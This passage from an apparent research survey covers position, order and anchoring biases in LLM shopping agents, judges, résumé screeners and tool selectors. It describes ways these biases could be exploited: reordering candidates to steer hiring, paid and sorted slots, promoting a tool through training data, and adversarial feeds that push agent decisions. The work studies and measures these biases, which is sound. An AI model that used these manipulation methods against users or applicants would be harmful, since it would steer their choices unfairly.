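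Buecheler and colleagues saw GPT-4o change in the same way. When the two products were identical, each extra 1% on the price of one lowered its log-odds of being chosen by about 1.1. The drop was only 0.3 when one product carried the best-seller claim, and 0.1 when one description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product and the other that 1 out of 10 returns it. The table applies these figures to a position bias of 1.2 log-odds, close to Claude's top-row advantage in ACES. It is only an illustration, since the position bias may also vary with the choice.

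| Products on offer | Log-odds lost per 1% on the price | Premium that offsets a bias of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical products (GPT-4o) | 1.1 | 1% |
| One of two has a best-seller claim (GPT-4o) | 0.3 | 4% |
| Two wordings of the same return rate (GPT-4o) | 0.1 | 12% |
| Eight varied products (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.016 | about 110% |

The audit's results also suggest that the first slot is worth more when the products differ. When a product carried the sentence "Recommended by audio experts", GPT-4o kept choosing it up to a premium of 25.7% if it was listed first, but only up to 13.1% if it was listed second. Half of that difference, about 6%, is a rough measure of what the first slot was worth, compared with 1% for identical products. The difference was larger for Jev, the decision model mentioned earlier, which kept choosing a product described as the number one best-seller beyond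 a 26% premium in the first slot but stopped at 4.2% in the second.

The format may matter as well. When Buecheler and colleagues showed both products in a screenshot, the model always chose the first at equal prices. When one product cost 30% more, the model still chose the first in 78% of trials. The more expensive product came first in only half of the trials, so the model must have chosen it in at least 56% of those, which means that being first usually outweighed the 30% price difference. But ACES also found strong effects in text lists, so screenshots can't account for the whole gap.

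The value of a position to a seller therefore depends on how much the competing offers differ. If several shops offer the same ream of printer paper at the same price, the seller in the first slot can win nearly every sale to a price-sensitive agent, but can't charge noticeably more. If the papers differ in weight, brand and reviews, the seller in the first slot wins fewer sales but may be able to charge a higher price.

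### Hotels and pairs of product pages

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) found a smaller effect in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* They asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels to a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who care about sustainability. They randomly varied the hotels' order, ratings, prices, number of reviews and other details. Each model made 3,024 choices in the main experiment.

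Across all the models, a hotel in second place lost 2.1 percentage points relative to first place, and a hotel in fifth place lost 3.7. A hotel lost 30 points when its nightly price rose from $129 to $249. Baig and colleagues estimate that coming first is worth $11.70 a night. This average is misleading, though, because Gemini 2.0 Flash had a first-place advantage of about 26 points, while most of the others were nearly neutral. If every model counts equally, the other eleven must average less than one point. The models tested included several from 2026, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

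The effects may have been small for several reasons. The models were mostly different from those in ACES, and every prompt described a traveller, usually with a stated priority. The hotels also differed a great deal in rating and price, so there were fewer near ties that position could decide. The models mentioned position in at most 0.7% of the reasons they gave, so a company that checks its agent by reading these reasons would miss even the bias of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

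Cherep and colleagues studied pairs of products with ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages before an agent reads them. The agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put one product in the cart. When the products kept their natural differences in rating and price, only 4 of the 17 models showed a significant order effect. When the ratings were equal, 13 did, whether or not the prices were equal too. Equal ratings also increased GPT-5's preference for the cheaper product from 25 points to 76, which is further evidence that agents react more strongly to price when products differ in fewer other ways.

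Twelve of the 13 models with a significant effect favoured the product they viewed second, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which both favoured the first item in the ACES text lists. A plausible explanation is that an agent reads a list all at once but opens tabs one after another, so it has seen the second page more recently when it decides. A platform therefore can't assume that an agent's position preference in search results also holds when the agent compares product pages.

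### Agents compared with human shoppers

In ACES and the hotel audit, the agent sees every option before choosing. In a real shop, it first has to decide which listings to open, and position can affect that step too. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) separated opening listings from choosing among them in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, and compared the results with field data on people. The agents searched more widely than people. They were less likely to open listings further down the page than those near the top, but this effect was smaller than in people.

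The agents also differed from people in that they were least likely to open listings in the middle of the list. The theory of transformers described earlier predicts a similar weakness in the middle, but the study doesn't show that the same mechanism is responsible. If the pattern holds on a live platform, a seller in the middle of a page might gain from moving either up or down.

Position affected the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before it answers. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle positions in every model that had one. The ACES figures, obtained without extended reasoning, may therefore overstate the bias of agents that reason at length. ABxLab supports this, since two of its reasoning models, GPT-5 and o3, had small and insignificant order effects when ratings and prices were equal. However, low effort is cheaper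 and faster, so a company that buys many inexpensive items may have good reason to use it despite the greater position bias.

Wadi and Ma's results seem to conflict with Cherep and colleagues' human baseline, in which people had an order effect of only 4 points, but the two studies measured different things. People who compare two open pages have already found both products, whereas people who scroll through search results may never reach the lower ones. Agents seem to be better than people at searching a long list, but many of them are more easily influenced by order when they compare options they have already found.

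### Platforms and paid placement

A platform can exploit this bias by changing how it sorts the results. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested what happens when the platform's interests conflict with the buyer's. In its simulated shop, GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting always bought the best product when the platform was neutral. When the platform listed its preferred products first, the agent bought the best product only 75% of the time, even though it could have sorted or filtered the results itself.

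A seller can often buy a better place on the page. In the same shop, the share of purchases in which the agent chose the best product fell to 63% when sponsored slots were added near the top of the results. The agent bought one inferior product in none of 60 trials when it was in its ordinary place, and in 48 of 60 after it moved to a sponsored slot. The agent had reliably identified the best product in the neutral shop, so the two products were not nearly tied. Perhaps it stopped looking once it found an acceptable product near the top.

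The "Sponsored" label can offset part of the benefit of a better position. ACES assigned labels and positions separately, so the value of a paid slot can be estimated by adding the two effects. The combined price-equivalent of an advertisement in the top row, compared with an unlabelled listing in the bottom row, is about 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, 64% for GPT-4.1 and 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In text lists, GPT-4.1 penalized the label so heavily that a sponsored product in first place would do worse than an unlabelled one in last place. A seller who pays the same amount for each sale or click could therefore get very different results depending on which agents visit the shop and whether they read the page or a data feed.

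The platform has an advantage over the advertiser because it can promote a product through its ordinary sorting rule, without a label for the agent to penalize. It can also measure the effect from its own records, while an outside seller would have to pay for placement to find out whether it works.

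## Order effects in pairwise judging and hiring

A company can have a model pick the better of two essays, customer replies or job applicants, using almost the same prompt that a shopping agent uses to pick a product. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, and an automated résumé screener is one example. The order of the candidates affects these choices too. Applicants have even less control over their position than sellers do, and studies disagree about which position is best.

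### How a judge compares candidates

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two candidates and the model names the better one or, if allowed, calls a tie. In listwise judging, the model sees several candidates and picks the best or ranks them all. In separate scoring, each prompt contains one candidate, and ordinary software sorts the scores. The order of candidates can influence the model only when it sees more than one at a time.

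The usual check is a swap test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported how often a judge's verdict stayed the same when two answers changed places, and most of the judges in that study favoured the first answer. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, call this measure position consistency:

position consistency = comparisons in which the same candidate wins in every order / all valid comparisons

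The inconsistent verdicts also show which position the judge favours. The preference is called primacy if the judge picks the candidate listed first both before and after the swap, and recency if it picks the one listed second both times. Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges and found that the same judge could favour different positions on different tasks.

Low consistency does not prove position bias, however. A judge that tosses a coin between two equal answers has no preference for either place, yet it names the same winner after a swap only half the time. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that occurred without a swap:

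excess = share of verdicts that change after a swap − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

Without this correction, a swap test would make Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B look more biased than it is, because the model changed about 9% of its verdicts on identical prompts.

### Typed decision models and newer judges

Lukassen and colleagues used this measure to compare seven LLM judges with eight typed decision models. Typed decision models, such as Jev, are the services described earlier that return probabilities instead of text. The position test used 439 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order.

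The two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had excesses of 37 and 21 percentage points. None of the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, exceeded 6 points. The typed models have not improved as much. Jev had an excess of 8 points, six of the other seven had more, and the highest, Tev1, reached 24. All eight met the researchers' criterion for bias, which was a 95% confidence interval with its lower end above 5 points.

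Converting a language model to a typed model can bring the bias back. Cloudflare's decision model Clef, which is built on Qwen3.8-27B, had a larger position excess than Qwen itself. The study doesn't establish whether the cause is the extra training, the form of the request, the way the software reads the verdict or the lack of an explanation. Either of the last two would fit Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that written answers are steadier than first-token probabilities.

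Companies still have good reasons to choose typed models. The typical LLM judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much per verdict and took six times as long. Six of the eight typed models also repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. That consistency helps an honest buyer, but it would also help an attacker, who could test an arrangement once and expect the same result in the real decision.

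Swapping the order can matter even when the winner stays the same. On about a fifth of the prompts in the position test and three others, the typical typed model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 10 points. A shift that large can make a case skip human review, as in the earlier example.

### Résumés in pairs and in lists of four

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found strong effects of order and option letter in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and averaged over all six orders of three candidates to remove them. The most direct recent evidence of order effects in hiring comes from *Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 audit by Roy, Majumdar and Deb.

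Roy and colleagues used public recruitment material to collect job descriptions for 14 roles in India, ranging from software engineer to surgeon, and put them into a standard format with GPT-5.6. For each role they generated a baseline résumé that met every requirement, then made 14 variants, seven by removing one to three required qualifications and seven by adding one to three desirable extras. For a software role, for example, they removed evidence of database experience or added experience with Docker, a tool for packaging software. Experts in the relevant fields agreed with the intended order of the résumés in about 80% of 186 judgements. Four models with downloadable weights evaluated the résumés: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B.

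All four models picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. The difference was 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra, though the paper does not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but this assumes that ties, which the models could also declare, were rare.

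The same preference appeared in lists of four résumés. Roy and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders, and the strongest résumé was the most likely to win overall. Its chances were highest when it was listed last and fell as it moved towards the top.

The résumés in each comparison were versions of the same invented career, which makes the test precise, but real applicants differ in many respects at once. The audit cannot show whether those differences would make the order effect larger or smaller.

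### Other audits find the opposite preference

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rank lists of four applicants for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. Being first on the list improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average, equivalent to moving one applicant in nine up by one place. This effect is small, but it was about twice as large as the largest effect of race they measured on the same task, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

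Their instructions allowed ties, and when all four applications had identical qualifications, every model ranked them equal every time. A pipeline that requires a strict ranking would not permit this. Vohra and Ravikiran left forced choices between identical applications out of their study because they expected position to be the only systematic influence on them. Allowing ties therefore removes position bias from some decisions, but the software still needs a fair way to break the ties.

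An earlier generation of models also tended to favour the first candidate. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 professions. Most substantially preferred the first candidate. The direction of the bias differs between studies, so an applicant who assumes that AI prefers the first résumé could easily choose the wrong position. The studies used different models, résumés and instructions, so they can't show why the direction differs.

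In one condition of his study, Rozado replaced the applicants' names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman. Several models slightly preferred Candidate A, so their label bias favoured men even though the prompt no longer contained the names. When he alternated the labels between men and women, the models chose men and women equally often. Someone who assigns labels by group could therefore cause discrimination, on purpose or by accident, even after removing the information that a fairness check would look for.

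### What separate scoring changes

Roy and colleagues also had the models assess one résumé at a time. This leaves no candidate order to exploit, although an earlier score left in the prompt could still act as an anchor. However, the models' judgements may not reflect differences in quality. The table shows the percentage of the 14 jobs in which removing one required qualification lowered the model's average judgement.

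| Model | Shortlist or reject | Score from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 93% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 43% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% |

A score out of 100 is more informative than a yes or no. For one software role, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, yet the model shortlisted both versions every time. But scores aren't comparable across models. The cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a company that changes models also has to reset its cut-off.

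Good candidates may still receive almost the same score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two sets of strong answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. If several applicants tie for the last interview slot, a software default such as alphabetical order would decide who gets it, even if the model is unbiased.

### Five options with one clear winner

Order has much less influence in BiasRecBench, a set of tests in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each test has five options, one slightly but definitely better than the rest. In recruitment, the best applicant meets all three criteria and the others meet two. In shopping, the best product satisfies every request and the others miss one. In paper review, the best option is an accepted paper with an average rating above 7, and the others are borderline rejections with ratings between 5 and 6.

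Tang and colleagues moved a weaker option to the first or last place and measured how often the model still chose the best one. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of choices that changed at all.

| Model | Paper review | Shopping | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.5 (2.5%) | +1.0 (1.0%) | −0.5 (0.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.0 (2.0%) | +2.0 (3.0%) | +2.0 (2.5%) |
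| GPT-4o | −2.0 (8.0%) | −3.0 (3.0%) | +3.5 (3.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.5 (1.0%) | 0.0 (0.0%) | +1.0 (1.0%) |

The paper's text gives GPT-4o's loss in paper review as 8 points, but its table shows a fall from 91% to 89%. The 8 may be the percentage of choices that changed. Some of the changes in the table are probably random, because the researchers used a setting that makes the models vary their answers.

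These results seem to conflict with the hiring audit, where a résumé with more qualifications often lost because of its position. The models were different, and BiasRecBench averages over two placements, so opposite effects may partly cancel in its accuracy figures. The comparison also shows a limit of counting qualifications. One missing qualification can make a large or tiny difference to how a model rates the candidates, and the size of that difference determines whether order can change the result.

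### Does order matter most in close comparisons?

The formula at the start predicts that it does, because a bias of a given size changes the outcome most often when the candidates are nearly equal.

Shi and colleagues found that consistency depended strongly on the gap in quality between the candidates and only weakly on the length of the texts. But their measure of the gap is partly circular, because they calculated it from the judge's own verdicts and counted inconsistent ones as ties. A judge that often gave inconsistent verdicts would therefore make the candidates look closer in quality than they were.

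Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoided this problem by using human ratings. They took 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades, and had six small models judge pairs from each collection in both orders. In the table, "close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gap in human ratings, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest. "First" is the share of inconsistent verdicts that favoured the first text.

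| Model | Readability: close | Far | First | Essays: close | Far | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 74% | 85% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 94% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 19% | 53% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 78% | 95% | 86% |

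Every model was more consistent on far pairs than on close ones in both collections, which is good evidence for the near-tie claim. But the claim has limits. Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on about half of the far pairs, so its bias was large enough to override differences that were obvious to people.

Lukassen and colleagues found the same pattern using the judge's own confidence. Across most of their tests, including those of position, typed models changed 30% of the verdicts to which they had assigned a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. BiasRecBench adds little on this point. Tang and colleagues repeated the recruitment test with a wider quality gap, but GPT-4o had hardly reacted to position with the narrower gap, so there was almost no effect to reduce.

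The direction of the bias is harder to predict than its dependence on close calls. When GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on readability and 3% on essays. An attacker who measured the bias on one task and used that result to steer the other would have helped the wrong candidate.

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength *θ* and estimates the strengths from many comparisons:

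P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)))

Mistakes in comparing two texts of similar strength barely affect the overall ranking, and random mistakes average out. This is a fair defence of LLM judges that rank a whole field in balanced order. It is weaker for an applicant who narrowly misses the last interview, because that decision depends on comparisons between similar applicants, where the judge is least reliable.

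The defence also fails if someone controls the order. If candidate *i* always gets the better position, which adds a bias *b* to its log-odds, the exponent contains *θᵢ* + *b* − *θⱼ*, as if the candidate were stronger by *b*. Further comparisons in the same order would make the inflated estimate more precise without correcting it.

### Who can choose an applicant's place

An operator can control the order of the résumés because its software puts them into the prompt. A recruitment platform could list applicants from a partner agency in the position its model favours. The experiments above show that position can change verdicts, but they measured the effect across planned orders, and none was designed to get a particular applicant hired. Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched for a favourable order, but they used products and films. It is therefore an inference that an operator could steer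 hiring this way, though doing so would require no technique beyond those used in the audits.

An insider with access to the prompt template could do the same on a smaller scale. Roy and colleagues tested malicious insiders who openly asked the model to shortlist an unqualified applicant. The models complied about 65% of the time without protection and about 1% of the time when the system checked the user's permissions and marked the request as user text. Reordering the applicants gives the model no request to refuse, so these controls would probably miss it, though the audit did not test this.

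Applicants could influence their place in the order only if the sorting rule were predictable, such as alphabetical order or time of submission. None of the experiments above tested such a rule, so its effect is also inferred from measured position bias. Alphabetical order would help or hurt the same people every time they applied through the same system. A supplier bidding for a contract could choose a trading name that sorts into a favoured position, though few job applicants would change their surname to do so.

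Submission time is easier to change, but harder to exploit. An applicant who wants to be first can apply as soon as the vacancy opens, but one who wants to be last has to guess when everyone else will apply. If the software divides applications into groups of four, an applicant's place in a group depends on how many people applied before them. Like a seller, the applicant would also need to know the model's bias, and the employer could cancel the advantage by judging each pair in both orders. An employee who can see the queue and knows when a batch will run already has most of this information.

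## Order effects among tools, offers and other agents

An agent that buys printer paper on its own may first pick one of several programs for finding suppliers, then ask the suppliers for offers and wait for replies. It may also see what other buyers' agents chose. Different parties control the order in which it sees the options at each step. The operator's software lists the programs, suppliers affect the order of offers by how quickly they reply, and a platform may rank the other agents' choices.

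### Choosing among equivalent tools

A model chooses which tool to call from a list in its prompt that gives each tool's name, description and inputs. Marketplaces offer many tools that do the same job, and providers often charge per call, so the model's choice determines which provider gets paid. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as translation services or weather forecasts, and generated 100 requests per group that all five could handle. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

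They then compared how often a model chose each position with the 20% expected from an unbiased model:

positional bias = ½ × sum over the five positions of |share of the position − 1/5|

Position bias is the share of choices that would have to move to other positions to make the distribution even. If the first of five tools gets 60% of the calls and the others get 10% each, the bias is 0.4. Provider bias uses the same formula with each provider's share.

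| Model | Provider bias | Positional bias | Highest possible share for one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 54% |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 70% |

The last column adds the positional bias to the even share of 20% to give the largest share a position could get. A position gets this much only if every other position gets 20% or less, so real shares may be lower.

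The two biases can hide each other. A model that always chose the same provider would show no positional bias by this measure, because that provider appears equally often in every position. Blankenstein and colleagues found that position mattered most in groups where no provider stood out. This fits the near-tie argument, but some of the pattern results from how the measure is calculated.

### Separating position from description

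The operator controls the order of the tools, but each provider writes its own entry. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, measured the effects of tool order and entry content separately. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to tools. For each of five tasks, they built tools that differed in only one respect: the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameters, which are the named inputs a tool accepts. They tested five recent models with extended reasoning switched off or set to a minimum.

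When two tools for placing an order differed only in a name, all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. When only one tool explained its inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus still chose the first every time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the better-described tool in 81% of trials. Descriptions had clearer effects when there were three tools, but for sending email, three of the models favoured a fuller description only when most of the competing tools lacked one.

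Parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. Renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut the tool's selection share to between 1% and 10%, even though the tool was listed first half the time. Renaming the field "receiver" did much less harm, leaving shares of 35% to 51%. The models probably took "recipient_id" to mean an account number instead of an email address, since the penalty largely disappeared when both tools described the field in the same words. A provider could therefore lose nearly all its calls because of one badly named field.

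This seems to contradict Blankenstein and colleagues, who found that parameters mattered least and descriptions most. But they scrambled the text describing the parameters, while Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure.

Position also lost its influence when only one tool could do the job. The models were given two email tools, only one of which could send copies. When the request didn't mention a copy, they chose the tool listed first in 81% to 100% of trials. When it did, all five models chose the tool that could send one, even if it was listed second.

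In another test, the two email tools differed in all four respects at once. For the four models with precise estimates, coming first raised a tool's log-odds of being chosen by 0.71 to 2.46. By the two-option formula, the first of two otherwise equal tools would get 67% to 92% of the calls. An operator could therefore send most calls to a partner's tool by listing it first, provided the rivals are close substitutes. Neither study tested an operator trying to do this.

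### Filtering for suitability, then choosing at random

To reduce these biases, Blankenstein and colleagues propose taking the final choice away from the model. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and lists every tool that could handle it, and ordinary software picks one of these at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced positional bias from 0.42 to 0.08 and provider bias from 0.34 to 0.11.

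In a test with eight tools per request, the filter hardly ever let an unsuitable tool through, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. When two of the eight were suitable, it found both in only 54% of cases. The published averages imply that it returned only one tool in the other 46%, which left nothing to randomize. If the filter tends to miss the same provider, or whichever tool is listed last, the bias remains but now arises during filtering, before the random choice.

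Random choice also ignores differences a buyer might care about. A slow or expensive tool gets the same share as a better one if both can do the job, so the filter would have to check speed and price too. A provider might also list the same service under several names to increase its chances of being selected. The method therefore works best when the operator has removed duplicates and the remaining tools are interchangeable.

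Changing the order of the list can't remove a preference for a particular provider. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-detection tool. The tool's share rose from 0.6% to about 13%, so a provider might gain an advantage by getting enough promotional text into a model's training data.

### Why the first offer usually wins

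Unlike tools, offers arrive over time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for Mexican restaurants or contractors. A buying agent searches for businesses, messages them and receives proposals that list items and prices. It can pay for one at any time.

The researchers first tested the effect of position in the search results using three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three positions about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the third in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches.

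The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. The first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the scenario, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. The rate was lowest for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of responding first as 10- to 30-fold, although in this case it was only 4.5-fold.

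A business in such a market has more reason to invest in fast replies than in better food or lower prices. If GPT-4.1's figures applied to a contractor that always answered third, answering first would raise its share from 13% to 60% with no change in its work. The contractor might send a standard offer before checking what the customer needs. A platform that relays messages could also influence the choice by delaying some of them, much as Moafi and Vashagh's attacker delays tools, but nobody tested this in the market.

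The percentages don't show that agents would reject a better offer that came later. If the proposals are equally good, taking the first one saves time and leaves the customer no worse off. The evidence of harm comes from another experiment, in which Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100. Consumer welfare, the value of the orders that met customers' needs minus the prices paid, fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that with more unsuitable businesses in the results, early proposals were more likely to be poor, and the agents accepted them anyway. Long lists may also have confused the agents, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from accepting early offers.

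### Position bias, anchoring or stopping early

Three mechanisms could explain why the first proposal wins. With position bias, the agent compares all the proposals but favours the one at the top of its prompt. With anchoring, the first price changes what the agent considers a fair price. The agent might also stop looking once it has an acceptable offer, which economists call satisficing.

Stopping early explains Bansal and colleagues' result better than position bias or anchoring alone. They report that the agents that always took the first proposal never waited to compare it with others. They describe part of the result in terms of anchoring, but a high opening price should make a cheaper second offer look more attractive, which would often help the later seller. Position bias is more plausible, but most of the larger models showed little of it in the search results. GPT-4.1 sometimes accepted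 a later proposal, so it must have waited in at least some cases, and position bias may have played a part in those.

The difference matters because a much better offer can overcome position bias, but only if the agent considers it. GPT-4.1's 4.5-fold preference for the first contractor over the third corresponds to about 1.5 in log-odds, so the third proposal would win more often than the first if its quality advantage were worth more than 1.5 in log-odds. If the agent pays before considering a later offer, that offer can't win, however good it is.

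An experimenter could separate the mechanisms by holding back all the proposals until the last one arrives, then showing them in random order. If the agent favours whichever comes first in the prompt, it has a position bias. If its preference for early arrivals disappears, it had been stopping early. Changing only the first price would test for anchoring. Until someone runs such a test, a buyer can't infer an agent's preferences from which seller it picks. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, therefore requires a model to pass a check for order effects before it interprets the model's choices.

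### Feeds and the difference between selecting and ordering

Agents also read feeds, such as ranked posts, search results or messages, before they decide. *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents scrolled through ten rounds of posts before making a decision. The selection and order of the posts changed, while the model, its assigned character and the final question stayed the same. In 2,785 decisions by four open models, a one-sided feed raised the share choosing the promoted option from 5% to 100% in the clearest cases. It didn't move models away from options they already favoured.

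The first version changed both the selection and the order of the posts, so its main result can't show which one mattered. The substantially revised version, Usman (2026), *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, tested them separately. Models read short posts arguing for office work or remote work, then made six decisions about a company's policies, each with an office option, a compromise and a remote option. In a susceptible model, choosing one-sided posts changed the decisions, but reordering the same posts had no significant effect. Usman also no longer treats the models' resistance to changing a favoured decision as an established pattern.

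The size of the effect varied widely between models. On a scale where neighbouring options are 1 apart and the largest possible shift is 2, replacing 45 posts from one side with 45 from the other moved the average decision by 0.09 for GLM-4.7 and 0.83 for OLMo 3. For OpenAI's Codex agents, which ran three versions of GPT-5.6, none of the 18 effects was statistically significant with the full set of 45 posts. Usman cautions that this doesn't prove the agents are robust.

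A warning that an untrusted system had selected and ordered the documents reduced the effect by only 0.025 on average, which could easily be due to chance. Telling shopping agents to ignore position also helped little.

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) studies feeds in which posts are ranked by the likes agents give each other. Each agent saw five posts, including an adversarial one. Spreading the adversarial posts across four accounts gave no reliable advantage over using one account when the number of exposures stayed the same. The experiment compared the whole feed with no feed, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking.

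Leaving posts out of a feed therefore seems to influence an agent more than reordering them, although Usman tested only one subject. Omissions may also be harder to notice, since the agent never sees the missing posts.

### Following other agents' choices

A feed can also show how many agents chose each option. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. It used 168,480 agents built on 13 models. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the titles either in random order or sorted by popularity.

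The researchers measured how far the recommendations moved away from the independent choices:

divergence = sum over the songs of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is a song's share of the recommendations when agents could see the counts, and *q* is its share when they chose independently. The divergence is zero if the counts change nothing. It was significant for every model, even when the songs were listed in random order, so agents followed the counts themselves. Sorting by popularity increased the divergence in 12 of the 13 models.

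This increase is not clear evidence of position bias. Sorting may have made the most popular songs easier to find, and the prompt told the agents that the list was sorted by popularity. When agents chose independently, most models picked titles from all 48 positions about equally often, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred titles near the top. However, order effects that cancel out can also produce equal shares.

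People in the original experiment had a much stronger position bias than the agents, probably because they did not look through all 48 songs. This agrees with Wadi and Ma's finding that people are less likely than agents to open listings far down a page. But the agents generally followed the crowd more than people did. The comparison is only approximate, since people listened to different songs and chose which ones to download.

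Early choices had lasting effects. In all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the choices of the first 30 agents in a group of 720 predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. People's choices moved back towards the independent ranking over time in 15 of 16 groups, but the agents' choices did not do so consistently. Reasoning models diverged less on average, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

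A seller who could place a few agents at the start might therefore gain more than one who pays for the top slot later. This is an inference, because the first 30 agents in the experiment were ordinary participants, not agents planted to make recommendations. The seller would also need to act early, before the counts grew so large that a few extra recommendations made little difference.

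## How a number in the prompt shifts a model's estimate

The recommendation counts in the song experiment gave agents some information about what others had liked, so following them was not obviously a mistake. A number can also shift an estimate when it carries no information. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in people in 1974. A wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. Their median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, according to *Anchors in the Machine*, which repeats the experiment on language models.

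### The anchoring index

The anchoring index expresses this shift as a fraction of the distance between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (typical estimate with the high anchor − typical estimate with the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a purchasing model estimates a fair price for a printing job. Its typical estimate is $200 when the prompt mentions $100, and $360 when it mentions $500. The anchoring index is (360 − 200) / (500 − 100), or 0.4, so each extra dollar on the anchor adds about 40 cents to the estimate. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. The index for the wheel of fortune experiment is 20 / 55, or 0.36. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses 0.49 as the benchmark for people.

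The index measures how far the estimate moves, whether or not the move makes it more accurate. If the printing job is really worth $360, the high anchor has improved the estimate. The "typical" estimate is usually a median, because a few wild answers can distort an average. When Bose asked a model about invented quantities, 3% to 4% of its answers were many orders of magnitude above an implausibly small anchor.

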